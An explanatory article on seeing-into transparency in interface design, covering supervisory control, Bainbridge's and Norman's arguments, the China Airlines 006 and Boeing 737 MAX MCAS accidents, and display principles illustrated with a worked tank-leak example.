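# Seeing-into transparency: designing interfaces that let supervisors observe automation

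## Why supervisors lose track of automation

Seeing-into transparency is the interface design principle that a person supervising an automated system should be able to observe what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The principle comes from human factors, the study of how people and equipment fit together. It is meant to help supervisors in cockpits and control rooms, who were sometimes poorly informed when they had to act as computers took over more of the work.

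Automation here means a machine carrying out a function that a person would otherwise perform. It includes both a controller that holds a tank at a set temperature and an AI agent that writes software. The supervisor is the person who watches the automation and may correct it, stop it or take over.

### Supervisory control

The standard name for this arrangement is supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, defines it as an arrangement in which one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. A control loop repeatedly compares the actual state of a process with the desired state and corrects the difference.

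Their simplest example is a lift with an attendant. The doors close automatically. If the attendant notices a passenger about to step in, he or she presses the "door open" button to reverse them. Otherwise, the attendant leaves the doors alone.

Supervisors of larger systems have more to do. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. In a nuclear power plant, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, but the operators must take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Unlike the lift attendant, who can see the doors and the passenger directly, a plant operator sees and acts through the computer and cannot be aware of everything happening in the system at once, so a great deal depends on what the designers chose to display.

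### Awareness, workload and trust

A supervisor has to maintain what is usually called situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting how it will develop. An operator might see that the level in a tank is falling (perception), realise that a valve is leaking (comprehension) and work out that the pump will run dry within ten minutes (projection). A mistake in perception affects the other two levels, since operators cannot interpret a reading they never noticed.

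Keeping track of automation takes effort. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task uses, and designers often introduce automation to reduce it.

Trust is the supervisor's expectation that automation will do its job, and reliance is the work the supervisor then leaves to it. Sheridan and Hennessy stress that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of its actual record. An operator who distrusts a sound system wastes time checking its low-level functions and may end up doing the job by hand. Operators can also rely on automation too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite work by Wood (1982) in which fairly inexperienced operators handed a task to a computer algorithm, although readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves. They add that making a system's workings more visible need not raise trust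 in it. A clear view of poor automation should lower trust.

### Out of the loop

A person who flies an aircraft by hand is part of the control loop. When automation takes over, the person is said to be "out of the loop", but the phrase blurs two conditions. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on the language of human oversight, distinguishes the control loop, in which a person acts on the process, from the information loop, in which a person knows what is going on. A captain who switches on the autopilot chooses to leave the control loop. Whether the captain also drops out of the information loop depends on what they can still see, hear and feel. Early research on poor "out-of-the-loop" performance was mainly about people dropping out of the information loop.

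The engineer Mica Endsley, whose three-level account of situation awareness is given above, attributes the loss to several causes in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. They are failures of vigilance, monitoring and trust; changes in the feedback operators receive; and a shift from active to passive processing of information. Only the change in feedback is plainly a fault of the display.

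Experiments confirm that the other causes matter. In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) review a study by Parasuraman and colleagues in which non-pilots did three tasks in a flight simulation: tracking a target, managing fuel and watching the aircraft's systems for faults. Participants who watched for faults themselves caught more than 70 percent of them. When automation took over this task and occasionally failed, participants who were also handling the other two tasks caught far fewer. The drop disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task. Divided attention therefore seems to have caused much of the drop. Eye-movement studies in the same review support this explanation, since people look at raw readings less often once automation is running.

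But some of the trouble comes from supervisors being unable to follow the machine. In another study that Gouraud and colleagues cite, power plant operators avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and sets out to remove them. The designer automates whatever he or she knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often the hardest ones, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who has to do them.

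The operator also gets less practice. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new output level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills and knowledge of the process both fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

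To take over, an operator also needs a sense of the current state of the process, which takes time to develop. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who must respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge thought operators could not keep track of automation simply by watching it more closely. Vigilance studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

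Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. The controller keeps correcting for a fault, so the displayed readings stay near normal and the trend becomes visible only once it is beyond control.

For this paper, Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies of process control and flight, some of them preliminary, and ran no experiment herself. Her argument has lasted because most of its steps are hard to deny once stated, and because accidents that fit it soon followed.

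### Norman's reply: poor feedback

By the end of the 1980s, many critics blamed such accidents on "overautomation". The cognitive scientist Donald Norman agreed that the problems they listed were real but disagreed about the cause. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argues that the fault lies in inadequate feedback and interaction. In his account, automation works well in normal conditions but shows the crew almost nothing of what it is doing, and then it reaches the limit of what it can handle.

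His leading case is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 bound from Taipei to Los Angeles in February 1985. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). At 41,000 feet the outer right engine failed to pick up power with the others, and later it flamed out. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by gradually turning the control wheel to the left, to about 23 degrees. The captain was watching his falling airspeed, and by the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control, and two people suffered serious injuries.

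Norman presents the crew as unaware of a developing problem and short of time to diagnose it. The NTSB placed more of the blame on the captain. He knew that the engine had failed, he had more than three minutes, and his training recommended switching the autopilot off at the start, but he did not know how hard the autopilot was having to steer. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, but gave the probable cause as his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments. In the last stage, the attitude indicator, which shows how far an aircraft is banking, displayed the roll right beside the airspeed dial, but he did not look at it. The accident therefore partly supports Norman, since the autopilot's effort was poorly visible, but the captain also missed a roll that was displayed in plain view.

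Norman uses a crash without automation to show that this kind of failure does not depend on it. In June 1979 an Air New England commuter aircraft came in too low on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and the captain died. The first officer had called out the deviations, but the captain had not answered. The captain was also president of the airline and had recently hired the first officer. He hardly ever answered, so the first officer could not tell from his silence that he might be incapacitated. Norman adds that he was possibly already dead from a heart attack. According to the official finding, as reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, investigators could not conclusively establish the reason but believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him. They also cited poor crew coordination. The case is still comparable to flying with an autopilot, because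 the first officer was relying on a silent partner and could not tell whether the silence was normal.

Norman imagines two captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer who flies by hand. For the captain, both are a kind of automation. As an engine weakens, the autopilot compensates without alerting the captain, while the first officer would probably mention that he seems to be correcting more and more.

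This is a thought experiment, and Norman had no trial showing that an autopilot that reported more to the crew would have saved Flight 006. He also saw that making information available is not enough. In both the 747 case and another he described, a fuel leak, the autopilot turned the control wheel in front of the pilots. During an informal replication of the fuel leak in a flight simulator, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. More alarms would not help much either, because crews already had too many unreliable ones. Norman wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, like the ordinary talk of a good crew, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it. He thought designers had little reason to try, because automation works well without such feedback until it fails.

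### The automation conundrum

Better engineering makes failures rarer without making the supervisor readier for them. Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. She argues in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as designers add autonomy to a system and make it more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983, when she suggested that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

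The conundrum concerns the supervisor's readiness and does not imply that reliable automation makes systems more dangerous overall. Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread through aviation. The danger lies mostly in the rare cases that the automation cannot handle.

AI agents have brought the problem back. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to them and argues that extended use wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It also argues that keeping a human in the loop helps only if that person can independently see into the loop.

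### The argument for letting supervisors see in

If poor feedback is a large part of the problem, the obvious remedy is to show supervisors how the automation works. The case for this remedy depends on five premises, and it is weaker if any of them is doubtful.

1. Supervisors fail partly because they cannot see what automation is doing. The word "partly" matters, because a display cannot restore a skill that has faded.

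2. A display can show the relevant workings truthfully. Bainbridge saw a difficulty here. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. Where people must monitor the details, she concluded, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even at some cost in efficiency.

3. Seeing the workings helps people foresee outcomes. A supervisor may follow each step and still not realise where the steps lead. Bainbridge also wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they never had to think about it.

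4. Foresight leads to better decisions and interventions. People do not always act on what they notice. Norman quotes a United Airlines simulator study in which captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach: a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground", and first officers were markedly reluctant to take control.

5. The gain exceeds the cost in attention. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload.

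## Two opposite meanings of transparency

Human factors researchers usually call this remedy transparency. Engineers in several neighbouring fields use the same word for hiding automation so well that users forget about it. A request for a "transparent" system can therefore lead to two very different designs.

### Seeing into and seeing through

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, names the two meanings seeing-into and seeing-through transparency. With seeing-into transparency, an operator should be able to observe automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Seeing-through transparency is the experience of dealing directly with a task, through technology so well designed that it seems invisible.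 Human factors researchers use "transparency" in the seeing-into sense, while people who work on computer networks, mobile communications or teleoperation (running a machine from a distance) tend to mean seeing-through.

Suppose an engineer is closing a valve on the seabed with a remotely operated arm. A seeing-through design lets the engineer feel the valve's resistance and smooths out the delays, so that the engineer thinks only about the valve. It succeeds if the engineer cannot tell that the arm's controller is there, so a message about the controller would defeat its purpose. A seeing-into design needs such messages, because it succeeds if the engineer can say what the controller is doing. It might show that the controller is limiting the grip because the valve stem is near its rated load, and that it will stop turning in two seconds.

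Seeing-through design is meant to free the operator's attention for other work. According to *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models* (Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson, 2020), researchers hope that seeing-into design will improve operators' understanding of automation, trust in it, reliance on it and situation awareness.

The list of things a transparent interface should show has grown over time. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) named responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities "and/or" effects, and required them to be directly observable in the interface. The Idaho report added inner workings and performance a year later. A display may show that a controller is responsible for a tank's level, that it is opening a valve and that the level is rising, but not the rule that determines how far the valve opens. Two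 systems can both count as transparent while showing different items.

To end the confusion, Skraaning and colleagues propose the word "apparency" for seeing-into transparency. They credit it to Sheridan and Verplank, who introduced it in a 1978 report on undersea teleoperators. Teleoperation is now one of the fields where "transparency" has the opposite meaning. "Apparency" is less ambiguous, since nobody would describe an invisible controller as apparent. But it has not replaced the older word, and Skraaning and colleagues themselves return to "seeing-into transparency" for most of their report.

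### Glass, translucent and black boxes

An interface can fall anywhere between showing everything and showing nothing. Skraaning and colleagues divide this range using the familiar black-box metaphor, add an intermediate kind of box, and match each kind with a depth of understanding.

A glass box lets operators see the automation's workings so that they can fully understand how it functions. The SAT model, a scheme for deciding what automation should disclose, takes this approach.

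A black box hides everything except its inputs and outputs. Its operators understand very little of how it works, and if the design succeeds, they hardly notice the automation.

A translucent box gives operators what Skraaning and colleagues call attainable comprehension, which is enough understanding to put together a simplified rationale for what an otherwise opaque system decides and does. They introduced the translucent category because they expect future plant automation to be too complex for anyone to understand fully. They found no existing method for designing translucent automation, and suggest borrowing from relationships in which one party relies on another without knowing what the other is thinking, such as those between a rider and a horse or a hunter and a dog.

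The translucent box can give the operator confidence without understanding, because a simplified rationale can be easy to follow and still misdescribe what the system did. The glass box lets people see what the automation is doing, but as Skraaning and colleagues point out, this does not give them a way to control it.

The term "black box" also covers both deep learning systems that not even their developers can fully explain and conventional controllers that engineers can model completely but choose to hide from the user, as in "fly-by-wire" aircraft controls. Only the hidden controllers are examples of seeing-through transparency in the proper sense, because hiding them is a deliberate choice, while the opacity of a deep learning system is a by-product of how it works.

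### Explanations for other audiences

Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, has added other meanings. Some researchers in the field use "transparent" much as human factors researchers do. Others reserve it for interpretable models, such as short decision trees, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Deep neural networks are too complex for that, so developers explain them after the fact by building a simpler model that imitates the network, estimating which inputs mattered most to a result, or drawing pictures of the network's internal structure.

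Both approaches can contribute to seeing-into transparency because they disclose something about automation. But Skraaning and colleagues note that researchers originally devised them for AI developers. A developer has time to study a model over thousands of cases to find out whether it is sound. A supervisor needs to know what the system is doing to the plant now and what it will do next. An interpretable decision tree does not help an operator if the control room never shows which branch it has taken. Conversely, a display can report an opaque system's current goal, last action and next step without explaining the underlying network. Newer research programmes, such as that of DARPA, the US military's research agency, are narrowing the gap between the two audiences by aiming their explanations at end users.

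Public disclosure is different again, and means giving facts about a system to people who do not operate it. IEEE P7001, a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, lists five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. Only the users can intervene while the system is running. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), a US House committee investigating the Boeing 737 MAX airliner criticised "a lack of transparency by Boeing's management". That criticism concerns what managers disclosed, which can differ from what the cockpit displayed. For example, the regulator knew that the aircraft had an automatic system that its pilots had not heard of.

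### What MCAS did

That system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines that did not fit under the wings of the old airframe, so it mounted them further forward and higher. This made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply and risk a stall. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first of two crashes, says Boeing needed MCAS to pass certification. Boeing also needed the new aircraft to handle enough like earlier 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training.

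MCAS activates only when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor reports a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). It then moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. If all goes well, the plane handles like an ordinary 737 and the pilot never thinks about the software. Skraaning and colleagues classify this as seeing-through transparency.

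The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. When Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Once the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to correct for a stall that was not happening. The captain brought the nose back up with the electric trim, which adjusts the same stabiliser as MCAS. This reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could act again. It activated more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes.

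The captain kept up with it, then handed control to the first officer without describing what he had been doing. The first officer trimmed too little each time, and the shortfalls added up. Towards the end he was pulling on the control column with a force of about 100 pounds, over the 75 that the certification rules allow, and the nose kept dropping. All 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, faulty sensor data activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crash killed 157 people (The Jakarta Post, *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report*, 2023) and brought the total death toll to 346.

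### What the pilots saw and what Boeing told them

The crew of flight 610 received several warnings. The stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran for most of the flight. Messages showed that the pilots' airspeed readings disagreed, as did their altitude readings. A light also indicated a pressure difference in the flight controls, but no message identified MCAS or the sensor.

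The pilots did have one direct sign that MCAS was active. A trim wheel in the cockpit spins when the stabiliser moves, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that crews would readily notice it. KNKT thinks the noise of the stick shaker may have drowned out the sound of the wheel. Skraaning and colleagues still slightly overstate the problem when they say that pilots had no way to infer what MCAS was doing. Its effects were visible, much as the autopilot's turned control wheel had been on China Airlines Flight 006, but its goal and the reading that triggered it were not.

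One message that would have pointed to the sensor was missing by mistake. Boeing's certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" alert on every 737 MAX for when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. But the software displayed the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the aircraft entered service, decided it did not affect safety, and left the correction for the next display update.

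Boeing deliberately left MCAS out of the manual. From March 2016 it proposed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the system be omitted from both the flight crew operations manual and the tables listing differences between 737 models. It reasoned that MCAS ran automatically in the background, that crews would not encounter it in normal operation and that existing procedures already covered a malfunction. The regulations partly supported this, since they exclude from the manual information that is neither related to airworthiness nor under the crew's control. The FAA agreed. According to KNKT, the discussions never covered the kind of failure that occurred on flight 610. Cost seems to have mattered too. Skraaning and colleagues quote a warning in the minutes of a Boeing meeting that presenting MCAS as new might have "a greater certification and training impact".

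Yet Boeing's safety analysis depended on pilots to counter a false activation of a system that nobody had told them existed. The company rated a false activation as "major", a step below "hazardous", partly because it assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds. That rating made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. In the simulator, Boeing tested a false activation that moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees, the original limit. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds but did not test a false activation at the new limit, and it never tested repeated activations.

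MCAS also fell short by seeing-through standards. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally interrupts an electric command to lower the nose. Boeing had to disable this feature while MCAS was acting, so software meant to preserve the feel of the older aircraft removed one of that aircraft's safeguards. The existing procedure also fit poorly, because it dealt with a "runaway" stabiliser that keeps moving, whereas MCAS stopped whenever the pilot trimmed and then started again.

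### Whether a better display would have been enough

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* describes the accidents as "a catastrophic failure of automation transparency". That description is fair but incomplete, because several other things also failed, and a display would have fixed only some of them.

The day before the accident, another Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same bad sensor and the same lack of information about MCAS. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations, the captain used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and the crew flew on with the manual trim wheel. They had some help, because the captain had talked to the engineer who replaced the sensor, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had warned that the aircraft was diving. So pilots could find the remedy from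 the effects alone, but it took them minutes when the safety analysis had allowed seconds. A plain statement that MCAS was lowering the nose because of the left sensor would probably have saved much of that time. KNKT similarly concludes that knowing about MCAS would have improved the accident crew's chances.

What a display signals matters a great deal. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section on Boeing's rejection of an MCAS indicator light. According to Skraaning and colleagues, the light in the early design would have signalled a failure of MCAS, not its mere activation. On flight 610, the software responded to a false reading as its designers intended. A failure light might well have stayed dark unless the software could have recognised the reading as false.

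The missing AOA DISAGREE alert might have helped engineers more than pilots, who had no procedure for a false angle of attack. KNKT thinks that if the alert had appeared on the previous day's flight, the crew would most likely have logged it, and the corresponding maintenance task would have led an engineer to check the sensor. Instead, the captain logged the airspeed, altitude and pressure warnings but not the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system and released the aircraft.

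Any new message would also have had to compete for the crew's attention. On flight 610, the first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed and spent much of the remaining time reading it. Air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes after they reported a flight control problem. Training records had already noted the first officer's difficulties with aircraft handling and the captain's need to improve his teamwork. An extra line of text among those alarms could have settled the matter, but the crew could also have failed to read it.

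The Ethiopian crash is hard to blame on secrecy alone. According to the NTSB, Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all 737 MAX operators four months earlier. Investigators disagree about why the aircraft still crashed. The Ethiopian final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, calls the activation of MCAS "unrecoverable". The NTSB maintained that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures then in force, and both it and its French counterpart complained that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to human factors, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The case shows that telling operators about a system is not enough to make it safe, but it does not show that a cockpit display would have failed, because a bulletin read weeks before a flight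 is a poor substitute for one.

Boeing mainly changed the automation itself. In the version KNKT describes, MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Boeing also restored the alert on all aircraft and prepared new training. If the sensor comparison had been in place in 2018, a 21-degree error would have kept MCAS switched off, and the crew of flight 610 would have had to deal with false warnings but not fight for control. A better display with the old software would have improved their chances, but it could not have removed the cause.

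### When hiding automation is defensible

Electronic stability control in cars is about as unobtrusive as MCAS was, and hardly anyone objects. It automatically compensates for loss of traction when a driver brakes or steers. Skraaning and colleagues credit it with saving thousands of lives worldwide every year and see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. But they cite no comparison with a version that does show drivers how it works, so the lives saved are not evidence that hiding this information is better. Still, a driver in the middle of a skid probably couldn't use an explanation.

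That suggests information about automation is worth displaying only if it could change what the supervisor does, since it always takes some attention. Hiding the automation makes sense when the supervisor will have no good use for the information.

For that to be true, the automation must rarely fail. If it fails often, people start working around it, whether or not the designer intended this, and then they need to know its state. But a low failure rate is not enough. KNKT reports 25 stick shaker activations during or shortly after take-off, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours across the 737 fleet. That is roughly one per ten million hours, yet two MAX aircraft crashed within five months.

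The failures also have to be contained. When stability control stops working, the car handles like an older one without it. A version that braked hard because of one false reading would be much closer to the original MCAS, which could push the stabiliser to its nose-down limit in two uncorrected cycles.

The final condition is that nobody is expected to step in. This is probably the easiest to check, because the safety analysis should show whether anyone is. If the analysis relies on a person to notice and correct a fault, that person has to be able to see it. The original MCAS failed this test. Boeing could have met it by making the system safe without the pilots, or by giving the pilots what they needed to act as the backup.

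These conditions come from comparing two cases and are not an established standard. Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on how to choose between the two principles and recommend human-in-the-loop tests of designs under realistic conditions. They also warn against showing everything, which would almost certainly overload operators.

Designers can hide automation from its supervisor and still make it visible to others. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility, which operators need in order to rely on automation sensibly, from traceability, which lets plant owners and regulators find out afterwards how and why it failed. For example, a car's stability control can work without drawing the driver's attention and still record faults for the mechanic.

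The answer can also change during a flight. An autopilot that evens out small gusts meets all three conditions, and a pilot would gain little from a report on each correction. When the same autopilot holds the wings level against a failing engine, as on Flight 006, it no longer meets them, because the captain will soon have to take over.

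## What makes an automated process observable

A captain who may soon have to take over from an autopilot needs to see how well it is working. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argue that designers must build in directability and observability from the start. Directability lets people redirect the automation when they see a need to. Observability lets them see what it is doing and will do next "relative to the state of the process".

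A label reading "controller: automatic" describes only the machine. An operator who can see that the controller is opening a valve because a tank is losing water also knows what is happening to the plant.

### Available data and observability

*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a report for NASA on airline pilots and their automation, distinguishes observability from "data availability", the mere presence of data somewhere in the interface. Observability depends on how much mental work a person must do to get meaning out of the data, so a control room can be full of instruments and its operators may still not know what is happening. Control theorists use the word more narrowly, for how well someone could infer a system's internal state from its outputs, however much work that takes.

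In *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, Fred Hebert, a software engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, illustrates the difference by showing a painting both as a heap of jigsaw pieces and as a bare outline. The pieces contain the whole picture, but a newcomer can learn far more at a glance from the outline. Someone who already knows the painting can manage with the pieces, which may be why experts who design a display find it clearer than its users do.

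Woods and Sarter found that pilots generally discovered they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, not from their displays. For example, the aircraft might fly past the point where it should have started to descend, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be too little time to recover. The finding draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, so it does not depend on a single experiment, but the report only summarises them and gives few figures.

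After an accident, people who know the outcome often say that all the necessary data was available. Woods and Sarter consider this remark typical of accidents in which a crew and its automation together turn a minor problem into a serious one. The remark applies to the attitude indicator on China Airlines Flight 006, but having that dial in the cockpit does not mean the feedback was good.

According to Woods and Sarter, a better test is whether the displays help people notice more than they were looking for. An operator who suspects a leak can call up the inflow and outflow and subtract one from the other, but the display also has to help an operator who doesn't suspect a leak notice it.

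### Events, the future and patterns

Woods and Sarter's first requirement for new displays of automation is that they highlight events and transitions. Cockpit displays of the time mostly showed the current configuration, so a pilot who had looked away had to remember the previous one to notice a change.

Displays should also show what should happen next and when. A pilot who knows that the aircraft should begin its descent in two minutes can notice if it doesn't. Without that expectation, continued level flight looks normal.

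Finally, people should be able to recognise a pattern at a glance, without reading the values one by one and combining them in their heads. If a designer arranges a row of gauges so that every needle points straight up in normal conditions, one tilted needle stands out, even to someone who has forgotten the correct value.

Woods and Sarter's model is the moving map that pilots use for horizontal navigation. It shows the present situation and what lies ahead together, in a form pilots can check quickly. They wanted something similar for climbs and descents, probably a side view of the flight path, but thought it would be much harder to design. They offered these requirements as targets for prototypes and did not test a display that met them.

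### Illustration: a controller hides a leak

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) uses a leaking tank to explain why operators need to see the automation and the plant together. As long as the automation can pump in enough water to hold the level, operators may not know about the leak. Bainbridge described this camouflage in 1983. The following example uses invented figures to show how much the choice of display matters.

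Water leaves a tank at 40 litres a minute. A controller holds the level steady by adjusting an inlet valve, which passes 100 litres a minute when fully open, so it is 40 percent open. A leak starts and grows by 1 litre a minute each minute. Ignoring lag, the controller opens the valve by one more percentage point each minute, so after *t* minutes it is 40 + *t* percent open. At minute 60 the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. The shortfall after *t* minutes is then (*t* − 60)²/2 litres.

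| Minute | Leak (litres a minute) | Level display | Valve display | Projected time until control is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Normal | 40% | None |
| 10 | 10 | Normal | 50% | 50 minutes |
| 30 | 30 | Normal | 70% | 30 minutes |
| 60 | 60 | Normal | 100% | 0 minutes |
| 80 | 80 | 200 litres low | 100% | Control already lost |

The level display is accurate throughout, but it shows no sign of the leak for an hour because the controller holds the level steady. By then, 1,800 litres have leaked away, and the leak is larger than the normal outflow. An operator who watches only the level doesn't discover the leak until the controller can no longer compensate for it.

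The valve display reads 50 percent at minute 10. This is early enough to help an operator who knows that the valve normally sits at 40 percent, which a mark on the scale could show. But the reading does not show how fast the valve is moving or how long the operator has to respond.

A projection shows the operator how much time is left to act. The valve has moved 10 points in 10 minutes and has 50 left, so at this rate the controller will lose control of the level in 50 minutes. The operator can now judge whether to finish another job first or send someone to the tank immediately.

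The projection holds only if the leak keeps growing at the same rate. If that rate doubled at minute 10, the valve would be fully open 25 minutes later, at minute 35, instead of the projected 50 minutes later. A real valve also moves slightly in normal operation, so a projection based on the first minute or two would jump around. The designer can steady it by averaging over a longer period, but then it responds more slowly when the leak gets worse.

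Neither the valve reading nor the projection shows the cause, because the valve would open in exactly the same way if a customer downstream started drawing more water at the same growing rate.

### Modes, targets and results

Many automated systems have several modes, or ways of behaving in different circumstances. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a navigation device with one mode for drivers and another for pedestrians. In a city with one-way streets, the two modes can produce quite different routes to the same destination. A person who loses track of the mode may give a command that is wrong for the current mode but would be right in another.

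A mode indication shows which set of rules the automation is following. Airliners have these indications, called flight mode annunciations, but Woods and Sarter consider them a prime example of low observability. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it". The automation makes some of these changes without an instruction from the pilot, based on its own logic and sensor readings. Woods and Sarter doubted that small adjustments to the labels, or reminders to read them aloud, would help much.

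The NRC recommends that displays show the current mode prominently and alert operators before an automatic mode change and when it happens. Operators should also be able to find out easily what caused the change. The guidelines also call for information on how operators' own duties have changed, because a new mode label alone leaves them to work this out.

A target indication shows what the automation is meant to achieve. In one NRC example, a display shows the band within which a controller should keep a steam generator's water level. If the level is outside that band, an operator can spot a possible problem without remembering the limits.

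Displaying automation beside the equipment it controls helps operators locate faults. If the level in the tank is falling and the valve is fully open, the controller is probably working and the problem is in the plant. If the valve is still at 40 percent, the controller or the valve has probably failed. When the two readings are on separate screens, the operator has to remember one while looking for the other.

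A display that shows both demanded and actual values can narrow the fault down further. If the controller has demanded 70 percent and the valve is at 50 percent, the controller is responding but the valve is not. A display of the demand alone would not show this fault. The NRC gives the example of an alarm that sounds when an auxiliary feedwater pump has not started within a set time of receiving its signal.

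In some failures, the result matches the demand exactly. On Lion Air flight 610, the stabiliser moved as MCAS commanded, but the command was based on a wrong angle-of-attack reading. A display needs to include the automation's inputs to reveal such an error. The NRC recommends showing the inputs and the quality of the data, though a display can flag bad data only if something in the system can detect that it is bad.

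### Distance to limits and spoken reports

According to Woods and Sarter, a crew needs better feedback when the automation is having trouble with its task, when it is nearing the limit of its authority, as on Flight 006, or when it is competing with another agent for the same control surface, as MCAS did with the captain of Flight 610.

Showing how close the automation is to its limits lets supervisors see how much it has in reserve. For the tank, the display could be a bar showing the valve's remaining travel, perhaps with the projected time until it runs out. The time would help because a reading of 90 percent is urgent if the valve was at 60 percent half an hour ago, but harmless if it has stayed at 90 percent for a year.

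Designers often use an alarm at a fixed threshold instead. Woods and Sarter object that such thresholds are often too early or too late. In the tank example, an alarm at 90 percent would sound at minute 50, leaving operators ten minutes to respond. An alarm at 45 percent would sound at minute 5, but also whenever ordinary demand rose by 5 litres a minute, and operators would soon learn to ignore it. Woods and Sarter prefer feedback that increases in stages. The tank's display might change the colour of the bar when the valve starts to drift, show a message when 30 minutes remain and sound an alarm when ten remain.

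Spoken reports, like the crew talk Norman wanted automation to imitate, can reach a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. At minute 30, a voice in the control room might say, "Tank level normal. Inlet valve at 70 percent and rising, about 30 minutes to its limit." The report connects the controller's effort with its likely result, so the operator doesn't have to.

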